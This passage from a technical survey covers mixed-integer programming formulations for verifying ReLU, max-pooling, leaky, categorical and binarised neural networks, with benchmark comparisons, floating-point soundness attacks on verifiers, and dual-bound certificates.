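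## Max pooling, leaky ReLU, categorical inputs and binarised neurons

A ReLU outputs the larger of two affine functions, one of which is 0. Other neurons take the maximum of more than two. A max-pooling neuron in a convolutional network outputs the largest value in a small window of the previous layer, typically 2 × 2 or 3 × 3, and a maxout neuron outputs the largest of several trained affine functions. Anderson and colleagues extend the subset inequalities of the previous section to the maximum of any number $K$ of affine functions $f^k(x) = w^k \cdot x + b^k$ on a box. With more than two functions, the resulting formulation is generally sharp but not ideal.

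### One inequality for each mapping

As with the ReLU, Anderson and colleagues take each maximum in the dual description over the whole box instead of only the region $D_k$ where $f^k$ is largest. This can weaken the formulation when there are more than two functions.

The inequality for slope $\alpha$ again splits into one piecewise-linear term per input. The breakpoints in $\alpha_i$ are now at $w_i^1, \ldots, w_i^K$, and the best $\alpha_i$ is one of them. Choosing a function $I(i)$ for every input $i$ and setting $\alpha_i = w_i^{I(i)}$ gives

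$$y \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{\eta} \Big( w_i^{I(i)} x_i + \sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k \max_{L_i \le s \le U_i} \big(w_i^k - w_i^{I(i)}\big)\, s \Big) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} b^k z_k .$$

Each of the $K^\eta$ mappings $I$ from inputs to functions gives one such inequality, though different mappings can give the same one. The formulation also contains $y \ge f^k(x)$ for every $k$. If $K = 2$ and one function is 0, the family is the same as for the ReLU.

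To see why the formulation is sharp, suppose that a split of $x$ evaluates function $k$ at a point where function $\ell$ is larger. Moving that share of the weight from $k$ to $\ell$ increases $y$. So if $z is free$, the split with the largest $y$ uses each function only where it is the maximum, and the bound agrees with the convex hull. If $z$ is fixed, the weight cannot move, and the bound can be looser than that of the embedding, as in the earlier three-function example.

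The formulation is also hereditarily sharp, subject to the reservation explained earlier. Fixing $z_k = 0$ leaves the same kind of formulation for the other functions, and that formulation is sharp for their maximum over the whole box.

### Separation as a transportation problem

A solver can find the most violated inequality by choosing $I(i)$ separately for each input. Trying all $K$ functions, each of which requires a sum of $K$ terms, would take $K^2$ steps per input. The primal form of this problem leads to a faster rule.

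Let $\lambda_i$ now be the weight for which $x_i = \lambda_i U_i + (1 - \lambda_i) L_i$. For each input $i$, the upper end supplies $\lambda_i$ units, the lower end supplies $1 - \lambda_i$, and function $k$ must receive $z_k$ units in total. Each unit assigned to function $k$ adds $w_i^k U_i$ to the output if it comes from the upper end and $w_i^k L_i$ if it comes from the lower end. This is a *transportation problem*, in which sources with fixed supplies serve destinations with fixed demands, each route has a profit per unit, and the task is to maximise the total profit.

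There are only two sources, so whatever a function does not get from the upper end must come from the lower end, and it is enough to decide how to allocate the upper end's supply. This is a fractional knapsack problem with capacity $\lambda_i$, in which function $k$ is an item of size $z_k$ whose value per unit is proportional to $w_i^k$. The greedy rule is optimal, so we allocate the supply to the functions in order of decreasing $w_i^k$ until it runs out at function $I(i)$.

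For example, suppose an input between 0 and 1 has weights 5, 2 and −1 in three functions, with $x_i = 0.6$ and $z = (0.3, 0.5, 0.2)$. The first function receives 0.3 of the 0.6, and the second receives the remaining 0.3. The contribution is $5 \cdot 0.3 + 2 \cdot 0.3 = 2.1$, so $I(i) = 2$. Substituting the three choices of $I(i)$ into the inequality gives 3.0, 2.1 and 2.7, so the second is indeed the smallest.

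The weights don't change during the solve, so sorting them once is enough. Each later search takes time proportional to $\eta K$. A weighted-median algorithm achieves the same running time without sorting.

Anderson and colleagues prove the link for a more general domain, a product of simplices, where the inputs come in groups and those in each group are nonnegative and add up to 1. A group of $p$ inputs gives a transportation problem with $p$ sources and $K$ destinations, which reduces to a knapsack if $p = 2$ or $K = 2$. The reduction therefore works for a box with any $K$, since each input has two endpoints and so $p = 2$. A ReLU has two pieces, so $K = 2$ and $p$ can be any size, which covers the categorical inputs discussed below.

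### Max pooling

For max pooling, $f^k(x) = x_k$, and each input has weight 1 in one function and 0 in all the others. The whole family then reduces to

$$y \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \min\big\{\, x_k - L_k(1 - z_k),\; U_k z_k \,\big\}.$$

This stands for $2^K$ different inequalities, which is 16 for a 2 × 2 window and 512 for a 3 × 3 window.

If all inputs range from 0 to 1, the bound is $y \le \sum_k \min\{x_k, z_k\}$. For four inputs all equal to 0.1, with every $z_k = \tfrac14$, the bound is 0.4, which is also the limit set by the convex hull. The $K$ inequalities from constant mappings, which form a big-M formulation by themselves, allow $y$ to be as large as 0.85.

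The formulation is ideal when the inputs share a common range. To check this, let $y_k$ be the contribution of piece $k$ to the output in the Cayley embedding. In that piece $x_k$ is the largest input, so every other input contributes between 0 and $y_k$. A point therefore belongs to the embedding exactly when no $x_i$ exceeds $y$ and $y$ can be written as a sum of contributions $y_k$ with $0 \le y_k \le \min\{x_k, z_k\}$. Such contributions exist whenever the formulation's constraints hold.

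This argument fails when the inputs have different ranges. Suppose all three inputs are nonnegative, $x_1$ is at most 1, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ can reach 2. The formulation allows $x = (1, 1, 0)$, $y = 1$, $z = (0, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. Half of the weight is on the piece where $x_3$ is the largest input, and since $x_3 = 0$, all inputs must be 0 there. The other half can contribute at most $\tfrac12$ to $x_1$, but $x_1 = 1$, so the embedding does not contain this point.

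### Better constants for big-M

Even without the full family, a big-M formulation for a maximum can improve on older ones. Anderson and colleagues' version contains, for each function $\ell$,

$$y \;\le\; f^\ell(x) + \sum_{k \ne \ell} C_{\ell k}\, z_k, \qquad C_{\ell k} = \max_{L \le s \le U} \big( f^k(s) - f^\ell(s) \big).$$

The constant $C_{\ell k}$ is the most by which $f^k$ can exceed $f^\ell$ at the same input. The earlier encoding by Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2019), as Anderson and colleagues restate it, uses a single constant for all $k$. This constant is the largest upper bound of any other function minus the lower bound of $f^\ell$, and the two bounds may come from different inputs.

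Let $f^1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $f^2 = x_1 - x_2$, with $x_1$ between 0 and 10 and $x_2$ between −1 and 1. The difference $f^2 - f^1 = -2x_2$ is at most 2. Bounding the functions separately gives a weaker upper bound of $11 - (-1) = 12$.

Using one constant for all functions also loses precision. Suppose a pooling window has three inputs between 0 and 1 and a fourth between 0 and 10. At $z = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0, 0)$, the separate constants give $y \le x_1 + \tfrac12$. The single constant gives only $y \le x_1 + 5$, because it has to be large enough for the fourth input even though $z_4 = 0$.

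On a general polyhedral domain, one can tighten $C_{\ell k}$ further by maximising only over $D_k$. This takes one linear program for each ordered pair of functions, so 12 for a 2 × 2 window and 72 for a 3 × 3 window. If $D_k$ is empty, function $k$ is never the largest and can be deleted.

### Leaky and clipped ReLUs

The *leaky ReLU* outputs $v$ when the pre-activation value $v$ is positive and $\rho v$ when it is negative, for a constant $\rho$ between 0 and 1 that is typically small. The slope on the negative side can keep gradients from vanishing during training. For $v = f(x)$,

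$$\max\{\rho v,\, v\} = \rho v + (1 - \rho) \max\{0, v\},$$

so the output is a fixed affine function of the input and an ordinary ReLU output. An invertible affine change of variables maps extreme points to extreme points and leaves $z$ alone, so it turns the ideal formulation of the ReLU into one for the leaky ReLU. The lower bounds become $y \ge f(x)$ and $y \ge \rho f(x)$, and the upper bounds become

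$$y \;\le\; \rho f(x) + (1-\rho) \Big[ \sum_{i \in I} w_i \big(x_i - \breve L_i(1-z)\big) + \Big( b + \sum_{i \notin I} w_i \breve U_i \Big) z \Big] \quad \text{for every } I .$$

Anderson and colleagues give these inequalities in expanded form and show that each defines a facet. The separation rule is the same as for the ReLU.

For the two-input neuron with $f(x) = x_1 + x_2 - 1.5$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the leaky output at $(1, 0)$ is −0.05. The big-M formulation allows values up to $-0.05 + 0.9 \cdot 0.25 = 0.175$ there, while the ideal formulation allows only −0.05. The same substitution works for any continuous activation with a single bend, such as the absolute value $|v| = -v + 2\max\{0, v\}$.

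A *clipped ReLU* stops rising at some level $c$, so it has two bends and is not a maximum of affine functions. Anderson and colleagues report similar results for it in an online supplement. The general theory guarantees an ideal formulation, since the Cayley embedding works for any finite number of bounded pieces. Building the function from two ReLUs is also exact with 0-1 phase variables, but the relaxation is weaker.

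When $c = 1$ and $v$ lies between −1 and 2, the convex hull of the graph allows an output of at most $\tfrac12$ at $v = 0$ and at most 1 anywhere. Writing the function as $\max\{0, v\} - \max\{0, v - 1\}$ and relaxing each ReLU to its triangle allows outputs up to $\tfrac43$ at $v = 1$. Relaxing the nested form $1 - \max\{0,\, 1 - \max\{0, v\}\}$ in the same way keeps the output at or below 1 but still allows $\tfrac23$ at $v = 0$.

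### Categorical inputs

Networks often receive a categorical input as a *one-hot* vector, which has a 1 in the coordinate for the input's category and 0 in the others. For example, a network that predicts whether a protein binds to a DNA sequence receives four coordinates for each position, one per base. Treating the input domain as a box, which bounds each coordinate separately, ignores the constraint that the coordinates of each one-hot vector add up to 1.

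With a single categorical feature, the ReLU's output is linear in the one-hot vector, $y = \sum_j x_j \max\{0, w_j + b\}$, and no phase variable is necessary. With several features, the activation depends on their combination. Let feature $g$ have $p_g$ categories, sorted so that their weights increase. Anderson and colleagues' ideal formulation has the upper bounds

$$y \;\le\; \sum_g \Big( w_{g,J(g)}\, z + \sum_{j > J(g)} \big(w_{g,j} - w_{g,J(g)}\big)\, x_{g,j} \Big) + b z,$$

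one for every way of choosing a category $J(g)$ from each feature. The lower bounds are $y \ge 0$ and $y \ge f(x)$, as before. For ten DNA positions there are $4^{10}$, or about a million, such inequalities, compared with $2^{40}$, about a trillion, for a box with the same 40 coordinates.

Consider a neuron with two features. The colour is red, green or blue, with weights 0, 1 and 3. The size is small or large, with weights 0 and 2. The bias is −3, so only a large blue object activates the neuron, and its output is then 2. The six upper bounds together say

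$$y \;\le\; \min\{x_{\text{green}} + 3x_{\text{blue}},\; z + 2x_{\text{blue}},\; 3z\} + \min\{2x_{\text{large}},\, 2z\} - 3z .$$

At the fractional point where the input is large, half green and half blue, these inequalities allow an output of at most 1, the average of the true outputs for large green (0) and large blue (2). The box inequalities allow 1.5 at $z = \tfrac12$, because the box allows the active phase to be fully green and fully blue at once. Big-M allows 1.6 at $z = 0.8$, even with the exact bounds −3 and 2 on the pre-activation value.

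The separation rule is again greedy. For each feature, it adds up the shares $x_{g,j}$ in decreasing order of weight until they reach $z$, then picks the category where this happens. It runs in time proportional to the total number of categories.

This formulation is ideal for a domain that includes mixtures of categories, but no real input is a mixture, so the formulation can be loose from below. For example, take a large input that is half red and half blue. The outputs for the two real inputs, 0 and 2, average to 1, but the formulation allows $y = 0.5$, the ReLU's output on the mixture itself. A solver must still require the one-hot variables to be 0 or 1.

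### Neurons with a step activation

In a *binarised* network, every weight is −1, 0 or 1, and each hidden neuron outputs 1 if its pre-activation is at least 0 and −1 otherwise. Bitwise operations can then replace most of the arithmetic, which saves memory and power. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (Kim and Luedtke, 2025) recodes the outputs as 1 and 0, which makes the activation a step function.

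Because of the jump, if $v$ can be any real number, the piece of the graph with output 0 covers only $v < 0$ and lacks its end point. The ReLU does not have this difficulty. Solvers accept only non-strict inequalities, so an encoding has to allow both outputs at $v = 0$. Proofs remain valid, but the encoding can produce a false counterexample. The problem disappears after the first hidden layer, where the inputs are 1 or −1 and the weights and biases are integers. The pre-activation value $v$ is then an integer, so $v < 0$ means the same as $v \le -1$.

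Shrinking the input region also helps less than it does for a ReLU. If $v$ ranges from $-\delta$ to $\delta$, the triangle relaxation of a ReLU allows an output of at most $\delta/2$ at $v = 0$, and this bound goes to 0 as $\delta$ does. The relaxation of a step function allows any output from 0 to 1 at $v = 0$, however small $\delta$ is.

The output $u$ of a step neuron is 0 or 1, so it serves as its own phase variable, and the convex hull of the neuron's graph is already an ideal formulation. *Single-neuron convexifications for binarized neural networks* (Han and Gómez, 2021) describes this hull for neurons with zero bias and no zero weights. Kim and Luedtke extended the result to any integer bias and to weights of zero.

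The hull is easiest to read as a rule about counting. Let $\lambda_j$ be $x_j$ if the weight of input $j$ is 1, and $1 - x_j$ if it is −1, and leave out inputs with weight 0. The neuron outputs 1 exactly when at least $t$ of the $\lambda_j$ are 1, where the bias determines the integer $t$. Kim and Luedtke's inequalities are then equivalent to

$$\sum_j \min\{\lambda_j, u\} \;\ge\; t\,u, \qquad \sum_j \max\{0,\, \lambda_j - u\} \;\le\; (t-1)(1-u),$$

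together with bounds of 0 and 1 on all variables. Each of the two conditions stands for one linear inequality per subset of the inputs. The proof is by elimination, as for the ReLU, and relies on $t$ being an integer, since otherwise cutting the cube at $\sum_j \lambda_j \ge t$ would create fractional corners.

A majority vote of three inputs, with all weights 1 and zero bias, has $t = 2$. Its big-M formulation is $2u \le x_1 + x_2 + x_3 \le 1 + 2u$. At $(1, 0, 0)$ this formulation allows any $u$ from 0 to $\tfrac12$, although the correct output is 0. The convex hull also satisfies $u \le x_2 + x_3$, which forces $u = 0$ at this point.

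### Do the step-neuron cuts speed up verification?

Kim and Luedtke tested these inequalities as cutting planes on nine binarised MNIST networks with two to four hidden layers. They limited the sum of the absolute pixel changes instead of using the earlier per-pixel limit, and gave the solver an hour per instance. Besides the hull cuts, they tested two kinds of inequalities of their own, derived layer by layer. The times and subproblem counts below are shifted geometric means over 445 instances.

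| Formulation | Time (seconds) | Instances solved | Subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-M | 211.7 | 376 | 9,228 |
| Big-M with single-neuron hull cuts | 258.9 | 370 | 9,501 |
| Big-M with fixed neurons | 40.6 | 388 | 78 |
| Big-M with fixed neurons and pair inequalities | 25.5 | 431 | 7.3 |

The hull cuts made verification slower and hardly changed the bound from the relaxation. One possible reason is that they require 0-1 inputs, so they do not apply to the first hidden layer, whose inputs are pixels with 256 grey levels. To check this, Kim and Luedtke repeated the test on Han and Gómez's networks, which take black-and-white images as input. There the cuts tightened the relaxation, but verification still took longer. On the smallest network, with one pixel allowed to change, the average LP bound fell from 24.5 to 6.2, while the mean time rose from 1.2 to 1.7 seconds. On a network with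 two layers of 128 neurons and two changed pixels, the mean time rose from 29 to 1,348 seconds.

The layerwise inequalities use information that is missing from the convex hull of a single neuron over all 0-1 inputs. For each neuron, a small integer program checks whether any input vector still considered possible can produce a given output. If none can, the neuron is fixed at the other value. A similar check on two neurons may show that they are never both 1, which gives $u_i + u_k \le 1$. Each program involves only one layer and has no big-M constraints. In the largest network, fixing neurons and adding the pair inequalities reduced the average gap between the best solution found and the LP bound from 180% to 14% of a reference value.

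One of the networks was tested with a limit on each pixel instead. The hull cuts again slowed the solver, from 99 to 147 seconds. Fixing neurons alone did not speed it up, but adding the pair inequalities reduced the time to 45 seconds.

### Curved activations

Sigmoid and similar activations have no linear pieces, so a finite mixed-integer linear program can only approximate them. The *envelopes* of such a neuron are the tightest convex lower bound and concave upper bound on its output. According to *Deterministic global optimization with trained neural networks*, researchers have known the envelopes of common activations for several years, but not the envelope of an entire neuron as a function of all its inputs. The paper examines the benefit of using the whole neuron's envelope, following a 2024 proposal by Carrasco and Muñoz. Even exact envelopes leave a gap around a curved graph, and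 a solver has to divide the input region to close it.

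## Searching a trained network for its worst case

A MIP-based verifier checks a whole network by combining the neurons' formulations and passing the result to a solver. Much of the work comes before the solver runs, in computing the bounds that the formulations need on every pre-activation value. Good bounds can also show that many neurons are stable.

A network with three ReLUs is enough to show each step. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between 0 and 1, and its neurons are

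$$a = \max\{0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1.5\}, \qquad b = \max\{0,\, x_2\}, \qquad c = \max\{0,\, a - b - 0.3\}.$$

Neuron $a$ is the two-input neuron of the earlier sections. The right class has the score $0.5b + 0.1$ and the wrong class has the score $a + c$, so the query is whether

$$a + c - 0.5\,b - 0.1$$

can be positive for any allowed input.

### Bounding the neurons

*Interval arithmetic* computes each neuron's range from the ranges of its inputs, layer by layer. The pre-activation value of $a$ lies between −1.5 and 0.5, and that of $b$ between 0 and 1, so $b$ is stable and equals $x_2$. For $c$, the method combines an output of $a$ between 0 and 0.5 with an output of $b$ between 0 and 1. The resulting range is −1.3 to 0.2, so $c$ looks unstable.

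The upper end of that range needs $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0$ at the same time, which no input produces. Interval arithmetic ignores such links between neurons. A linear program can take some of them into account by maximising $a - b - 0.3$ over the relaxed formulations of the earlier neurons. The triangle relaxation of $a$ gives $a \le (x_1 + x_2)/4$, so

$$a - x_2 - 0.3 \;\le\; \tfrac14 x_1 - \tfrac34 x_2 - 0.3 \;\le\; -0.05 .$$

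Neuron $c$ is therefore never active, and we can replace it with 0. Requiring the phase variable of $a$ to be an integer would turn the subproblem into a small MIP whose maximum is the exact value, −0.3. That is unnecessary here because the bound of −0.05 already shows that $c$ is inactive.

LP-based tightening solves two linear programs per neuron, one for the upper bound and one for the lower. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) notes that this scales badly to deep and large networks. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, 2017) reduce the computation by tightening progressively. Their verifier, MIPVerify, starts with interval arithmetic and solves linear programs only for neurons that could still be either active or inactive. It computes the upper bound first and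 skips the lower one if the upper one shows that the neuron is inactive. It never needs a linear program in the first layer, because the inputs vary independently and interval arithmetic is exact there.

### Relaxing, cutting and branching

Only $a$ still needs a 0-1 variable. The formulations are simple to join because the output variable of one neuron is an input variable of the next. With $b = x_2$ and $c = 0$, the objective becomes $a - 0.5\,x_2 - 0.1$.

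The solver first maximises the difference in scores over the big-M relaxation. It finds a maximum of 0.15 at big-M's false point from the earlier sections, $x = (1, 0)$ with $a = 0.25$ and $z = 0.5$. This value is positive, so the bound doesn't prove the claim. The input isn't a counterexample either, because running the network on it gives $a = 0$ and a difference of −0.1.

The solver next adds the hull inequalities through a *callback*, a user-supplied function that solvers such as Gurobi call with their current fractional solution. The callback applies the separation rule to each unstable neuron and returns any violated inequality. Here it returns $a \le x_2 - 0.5z$, which together with $a \le 0.5z$ again limits $a$ to at most $0.5\,x_2$. This lowers the bound to −0.1, which completes the proof.

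Without the cut, the solver would need two subproblems, one for each value of $z$, to reach the same bound. In a larger network, the solver alternates between cutting and branching until it finds a proof or a counterexample.

The other outcome occurs if we add 0.2 to the wrong class's score. The relaxation with the cut then has a maximum of $+0.1$, at $x = (1, 1)$ with $a = 0.5$. Running the network on this input gives the same difference in scores, so the input is a counterexample.

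A verifier can treat each wrong class in a separate program, or it can cover them all in one program by adding a neuron that outputs the largest score among the wrong classes. Tjeng and colleagues use the single program. They first discard any class whose highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of another class, since the network can never predict that class.

### Other questions about the same network

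The same encoding can find the *smallest adversarial perturbation* by minimising the distance from the original image $\tilde x$ to a misclassified image $x$. If the distance is the largest change to any pixel, the program minimises one extra variable $\delta$ subject to $-\delta \le x_i - \tilde x_i \le \delta$ for every pixel $i$. A verifier that only answers yes-or-no queries can find the same number by binary search on $\varepsilon$.

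The answer also shows how much incomplete verifiers underestimate robustness. On small MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues compared the true smallest perturbation with the lower bounds from several incomplete verifiers. When they measured a perturbation by its largest change to any pixel, the best of these bounds was less than half the true value. A network that is robust up to $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would then be proved robust only up to some value below 0.05.

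*Output range analysis* maximises and minimises one output over the input region. The solver has to close the gap between its best solution and its dual bound, or else report an approximate range, because the sign of the optimum isn't enough to determine the range.

In other applications the inputs are decisions. Anderson and colleagues mention reinforcement learning, where a network may estimate the future cost of an action and the program searches for the action with the lowest estimate. A good feasible solution is useful by itself, and the dual bound limits how much better another action could be. These problems can be harder than robustness queries on the same network because the inputs range over all allowed decisions instead of a small box around one image, so the neurons' ranges are wider and fewer neurons are stable.

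### Early MIP verifiers

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) names three groups that used 0-1 variables for ReLU phases in 2017: Lomuscio and Maganti; Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess; and Fischetti and Jo. The main alternative was Reluplex, which splits the problem into cases by ReLU phase as needed and could take a few hours to answer one query about a network with 300 hidden neurons. Tjeng and colleagues report that MIPVerify found smallest perturbations 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex.

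Tjeng and colleagues also compared MIPVerify with earlier MIP verifiers. None of those had public code, so they made the comparison indirectly, by removing one feature of MIPVerify at a time. They report that none of the earlier verifiers tightened bounds progressively or computed them for the box around the image being tested. All except Fischetti and Jo's also used one constant $M = \max\{-l, u\}$ in place of separate bounds $l$ and $u$. They ran the tests on a convolutional MNIST classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

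| Version of MIPVerify | Bounding (s) | Solving (s) | Mean subproblems | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.44 | 0.08 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Linear programs from the start | 7.66 | 0.11 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Bounds for all possible images | 1.49 | 56.47 | 650 | 0.47% |
| One constant $M$ for both bounds | 4,465 | 133 | 1,279 | 3% |

(The third row leaves out about an hour of bounding that the verifier does only once for all images.)

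The three-neuron network shows why the single constant performs so poorly. For neuron $a$ the constant is 1.5, so the relaxation treats the pre-activation value as if it ran from −1.5 to 1.5 and allows any $a$ up to $(x_1 + x_2)/2$. The linear program for $c$ then returns an upper bound of 0.2, no better than interval arithmetic, and $c$ keeps its 0-1 variable. A loose constant in one layer weakens the bounds of every later layer. The bounding time in the last row can't be due to the number of linear programs, since running them from the start took only 7.66 seconds, so each one must have become much slower to solve.

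With all its features enabled, MIPVerify found a counterexample for 4.38% of the MNIST test images, counting images that the network already misclassified, and proved robustness for all the others. According to Tjeng and colleagues, this was the first time such a percentage had been determined exactly for an MNIST classifier at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. A strong gradient attack on the same network had found counterexamples for 4.11%. The attack missed far more on a network tested at $\varepsilon = 0.4$, where it found counterexamples for 39.22% of the images and the exact figure was 48.98%.

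### What stable neurons are worth

Verification time depends more on how many neurons remain unstable in the box around an image than on the total number of ReLUs, as Tjeng and colleagues' results for MNIST at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ show:

| Network and training method | ReLUs | Unstable (mean) | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, trained with LP bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 |
| Same architecture, trained on adversarial images | 4,804 | 546 | 136 |
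| Large convolutional, trained with LP bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 46 |
| One hidden layer, trained with semidefinite bounds | 500 | 298 | 312 |

The smallest network took the longest to verify. It had about as many unstable neurons as the largest, and the verifier couldn't discard any wrong classes for it, compared with about seven on average for the largest. Stable neurons also explain how the method could handle a residual network with 107,496 ReLUs on the CIFAR-10 colour images, reaching its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of the test images.

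Training therefore has a large effect on how easy a network is to verify. Tjeng and colleagues suggested penalizing unstable neurons during training and found that setting small weights to zero also helps. Anderson and colleagues included this technique in their test of the hull inequalities.

### Do hull inequalities speed up the search?

Anderson and colleagues used a small MNIST network. Its first layer is convolutional, with 676 ReLUs that each take a 4 × 4 patch of the image as input. A linear convolutional layer follows, then a layer of 16 ReLUs and the ten scores. They trained it once normally and once with *L1 regularisation*, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and so pushes many weights towards zero. For each version they chose 100 test images at random, each with a random wrong class, and set $\varepsilon = 0.1$. They gave Gurobi 7.5.2 one processor thread and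 30 minutes per instance.

The times below are shifted geometric means, which give less weight to very slow instances than an ordinary average does. The gap is the relative difference between the best solution found and the dual bound when the solver stopped.

| Formulation | Time, normal (s) | Gap, normal | Time, L1 (s) | Gap, L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-M with hull cuts | 174 | 0.53% | 9 | 0% |
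| Big-M with Gurobi's cuts | 1,233 | 6.03% | 435 | 1.80% |
| Extended with Gurobi's cuts | 890 | 1.26% | 1,120 | 3.00% |
| Big-M without cuts | 1,800 | 125.6% | 1,646 | 21.52% |

On the normally trained network, hull cuts were seven times as fast as Gurobi's own cuts. Big-M solved none of the 100 instances without cuts, and with Gurobi's cuts it reached the time limit on 79. The extended formulation reached the limit on 19. Hull cuts were the fastest method on 81 instances and the extended formulation on 6. Big-M was never the fastest, so apparently no method solved the remaining 13.

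L1 regularisation made the network much easier to verify. Bounds alone showed that 73.1% of its ReLUs were stable, compared with 27.8% in the other network. As a result, about 186 of its 692 ReLUs needed a 0-1 variable, instead of about 500. Hull cuts then solved every instance in less than two minutes and were always the fastest method. Big-M with Gurobi's cuts still failed on 30 instances, and the extended formulation didn't benefit from the regularisation. The regularised network was also slightly more accurate, at 98.0% against 97.2%, though it had trained for 100 passes over the data instead of 15.

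The runs with hull cuts had Gurobi's own cuts switched off, so the reported times compare the two kinds of cuts separately, and the experiment did not test them together. Anderson and colleagues also measured the time to find the exact maximum. A verifier can stop as soon as it knows the maximum's sign, which may take much less time.

Anderson and colleagues also tried a larger network, whose three ReLU layers have 3,604 neurons in total, at $\varepsilon = 10/256$. They compared only the dual bounds before branching. The plain big-M relaxation gave an average bound of 302 in 3 seconds. A few rounds of hull cuts lowered it to 255 in 8 seconds. Gurobi's own cuts reached 247 in 613 seconds, but only 290 when Gurobi was limited to 15 seconds. The extended formulation was so large that Gurobi couldn't solve even its linear program within half an hour.

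Hull cuts gave most of the improvement in a small fraction of the time. But a proof of robustness requires a bound below zero, and 255 is far above that. Branching would have to lower the bound the rest of the way, which may be impractical with thousands of neurons.

### Later evidence

Gurobi 7.5.2 dates from 2017, so the factor of seven may not hold for a current solver. It may not hold for other types of neuron either, since hull cuts slowed the solver down in Kim and Luedtke's 2025 tests on binarised networks.

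Bound tightening still helps in recent work, but the gains are more modest. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) compared bounds from optimisation subproblems with the looser bounds from interval arithmetic. The tighter bounds raised the share of stable neurons by 5.5 percent on average. On instances that the solver finished with both sets of bounds, they cut the solution time to 0.57 of its former value (geometric mean). However, they did little to increase the number of instances solved within the time limit.

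Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, reformulate the query for different hardware, Ising machines, which search for the minimum of a quadratic function of binary variables. They report half as many binary variables as an encoding with one variable per piece. For a ReLU, this means one variable instead of two, the same number as big-M.

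Their other idea applies when the search reaches a combination of phases that no input can produce. The search then looks for a small subset of those phases that is already impossible, so that one cut removes every combination containing that subset. Helly's theorem on intersecting convex sets bounds the size of the subset in terms of the number of inputs. For shallow networks with a fixed number of inputs, the number of rounds is therefore polynomial in the size of the network, but the exponent grows with the number of inputs, which is 784 for an MNIST image.

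### When a proof fails in floating point

The argument so far assumes exact arithmetic, but computers store real numbers in *floating point*, with a limited number of digits, and round after every operation. In single precision, adding 1 to $10^8$ gives $10^8$ again, so $10^8 + 1 - 10^8$ comes out as 0 or 1 depending on the order of the operations. The solver and the deployed network round differently, so a property that the solver reports as proved may be false for the deployed network.

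Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point error to attack MIPVerify. They took an image that MIPVerify had certified as robust and darkened it until they found the brightness at which the verdict changed. Just on the robust side of that point, MIPVerify still certifies the image, but the margin is tiny. They then searched the allowed box for the image with the smallest margin and added random changes of about $10^{-7}$ to it until the network, run in floating-point arithmetic, misclassified it.

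They tested five implementations of the same convolution on 32 images from each of two datasets, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of them, they found a counterexample that MIPVerify had ruled out. Winograd convolution, a fast method that had the largest rounding errors of the five, accounted for 32 of the 82.

These images were chosen to lie extremely close to the boundary, so the result is weak evidence of how often an ordinary proof is wrong. A safety margin, such as verifying $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and claiming only 0.09999, may not be enough, because Jia and Rinard point out that no floating-point complete verifier of the time gave any guarantee about how large the margin had to be. Someone who supplies the network can also make the errors larger. Jia and Rinard built a network in which one neuron is never active in exact arithmetic but becomes active through rounding. Multiplying the scores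 by $10^7$ then makes a negligible error large enough to clearly change the class. CROWN, an incomplete verifier whose looser bounds had protected it from the first attack, gave a wrong result on this network.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, extend the objection to verifiers that do control their own rounding. Such a verifier correctly bounds the network's output in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network's output also depends on the precision and order of its operations. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect this precision and order and change their behaviour accordingly, much as the sum above gives 0 or 1. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. They also argue that bounding the deployed network's output is a significantly harder computational problem.

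### Safe bounds and checkable certificates

One way to avoid rounding error is to use an exact solver that computes with fractions. Jia and Rinard doubt that it would be fast enough, and the neuron bounds would also have to be exact. Another way, which takes less computation, is to accept an approximate solution and derive a guaranteed valid bound from it.

Write the relaxation as $As \le d$, where the vector $s$ contains all the variables and each $s_i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$. Suppose the solver returns approximate dual values $\lambda \ge 0$ for the objective $g \cdot s$. Let $r = g - A^{\top}\lambda$ be the part of the objective that they fail to match. Then

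$$g \cdot s \;=\; \lambda \cdot As + r \cdot s \;\le\; \lambda \cdot d + \sum_i \max\{r_i l_i,\; r_i u_i\}.$$

This holds for any nonnegative $\lambda$, however inaccurate. Rounding every step of the right-hand side's computation upwards, called *directed rounding*, gives a valid bound.

In the three-neuron network, the exact dual values are $\tfrac12$ for $a - 0.5z \le 0$ and $\tfrac12$ for $a - x_2 + 0.5z \le 0$. If the solver returns 0.499 and 0.5 instead, the unmatched part of the objective is $0.001a - 0.0005z$, which is at most 0.0005 because $a \le 0.5$ and $z \ge 0$. The bound on the score difference rises from −0.1 to −0.0995, which still proves the claim.

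The dual values can also serve as a certificate that someone else can check. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) describes two kinds. A *dual-bound certificate* for $g \cdot s \le \beta$ is a rational vector $\lambda \ge 0$ with $A^{\top}\lambda = g$ and $\lambda \cdot d \le \beta$. A *Farkas certificate*, which proves that a system has no solution, instead requires $A^{\top}\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda \cdot d < 0$.

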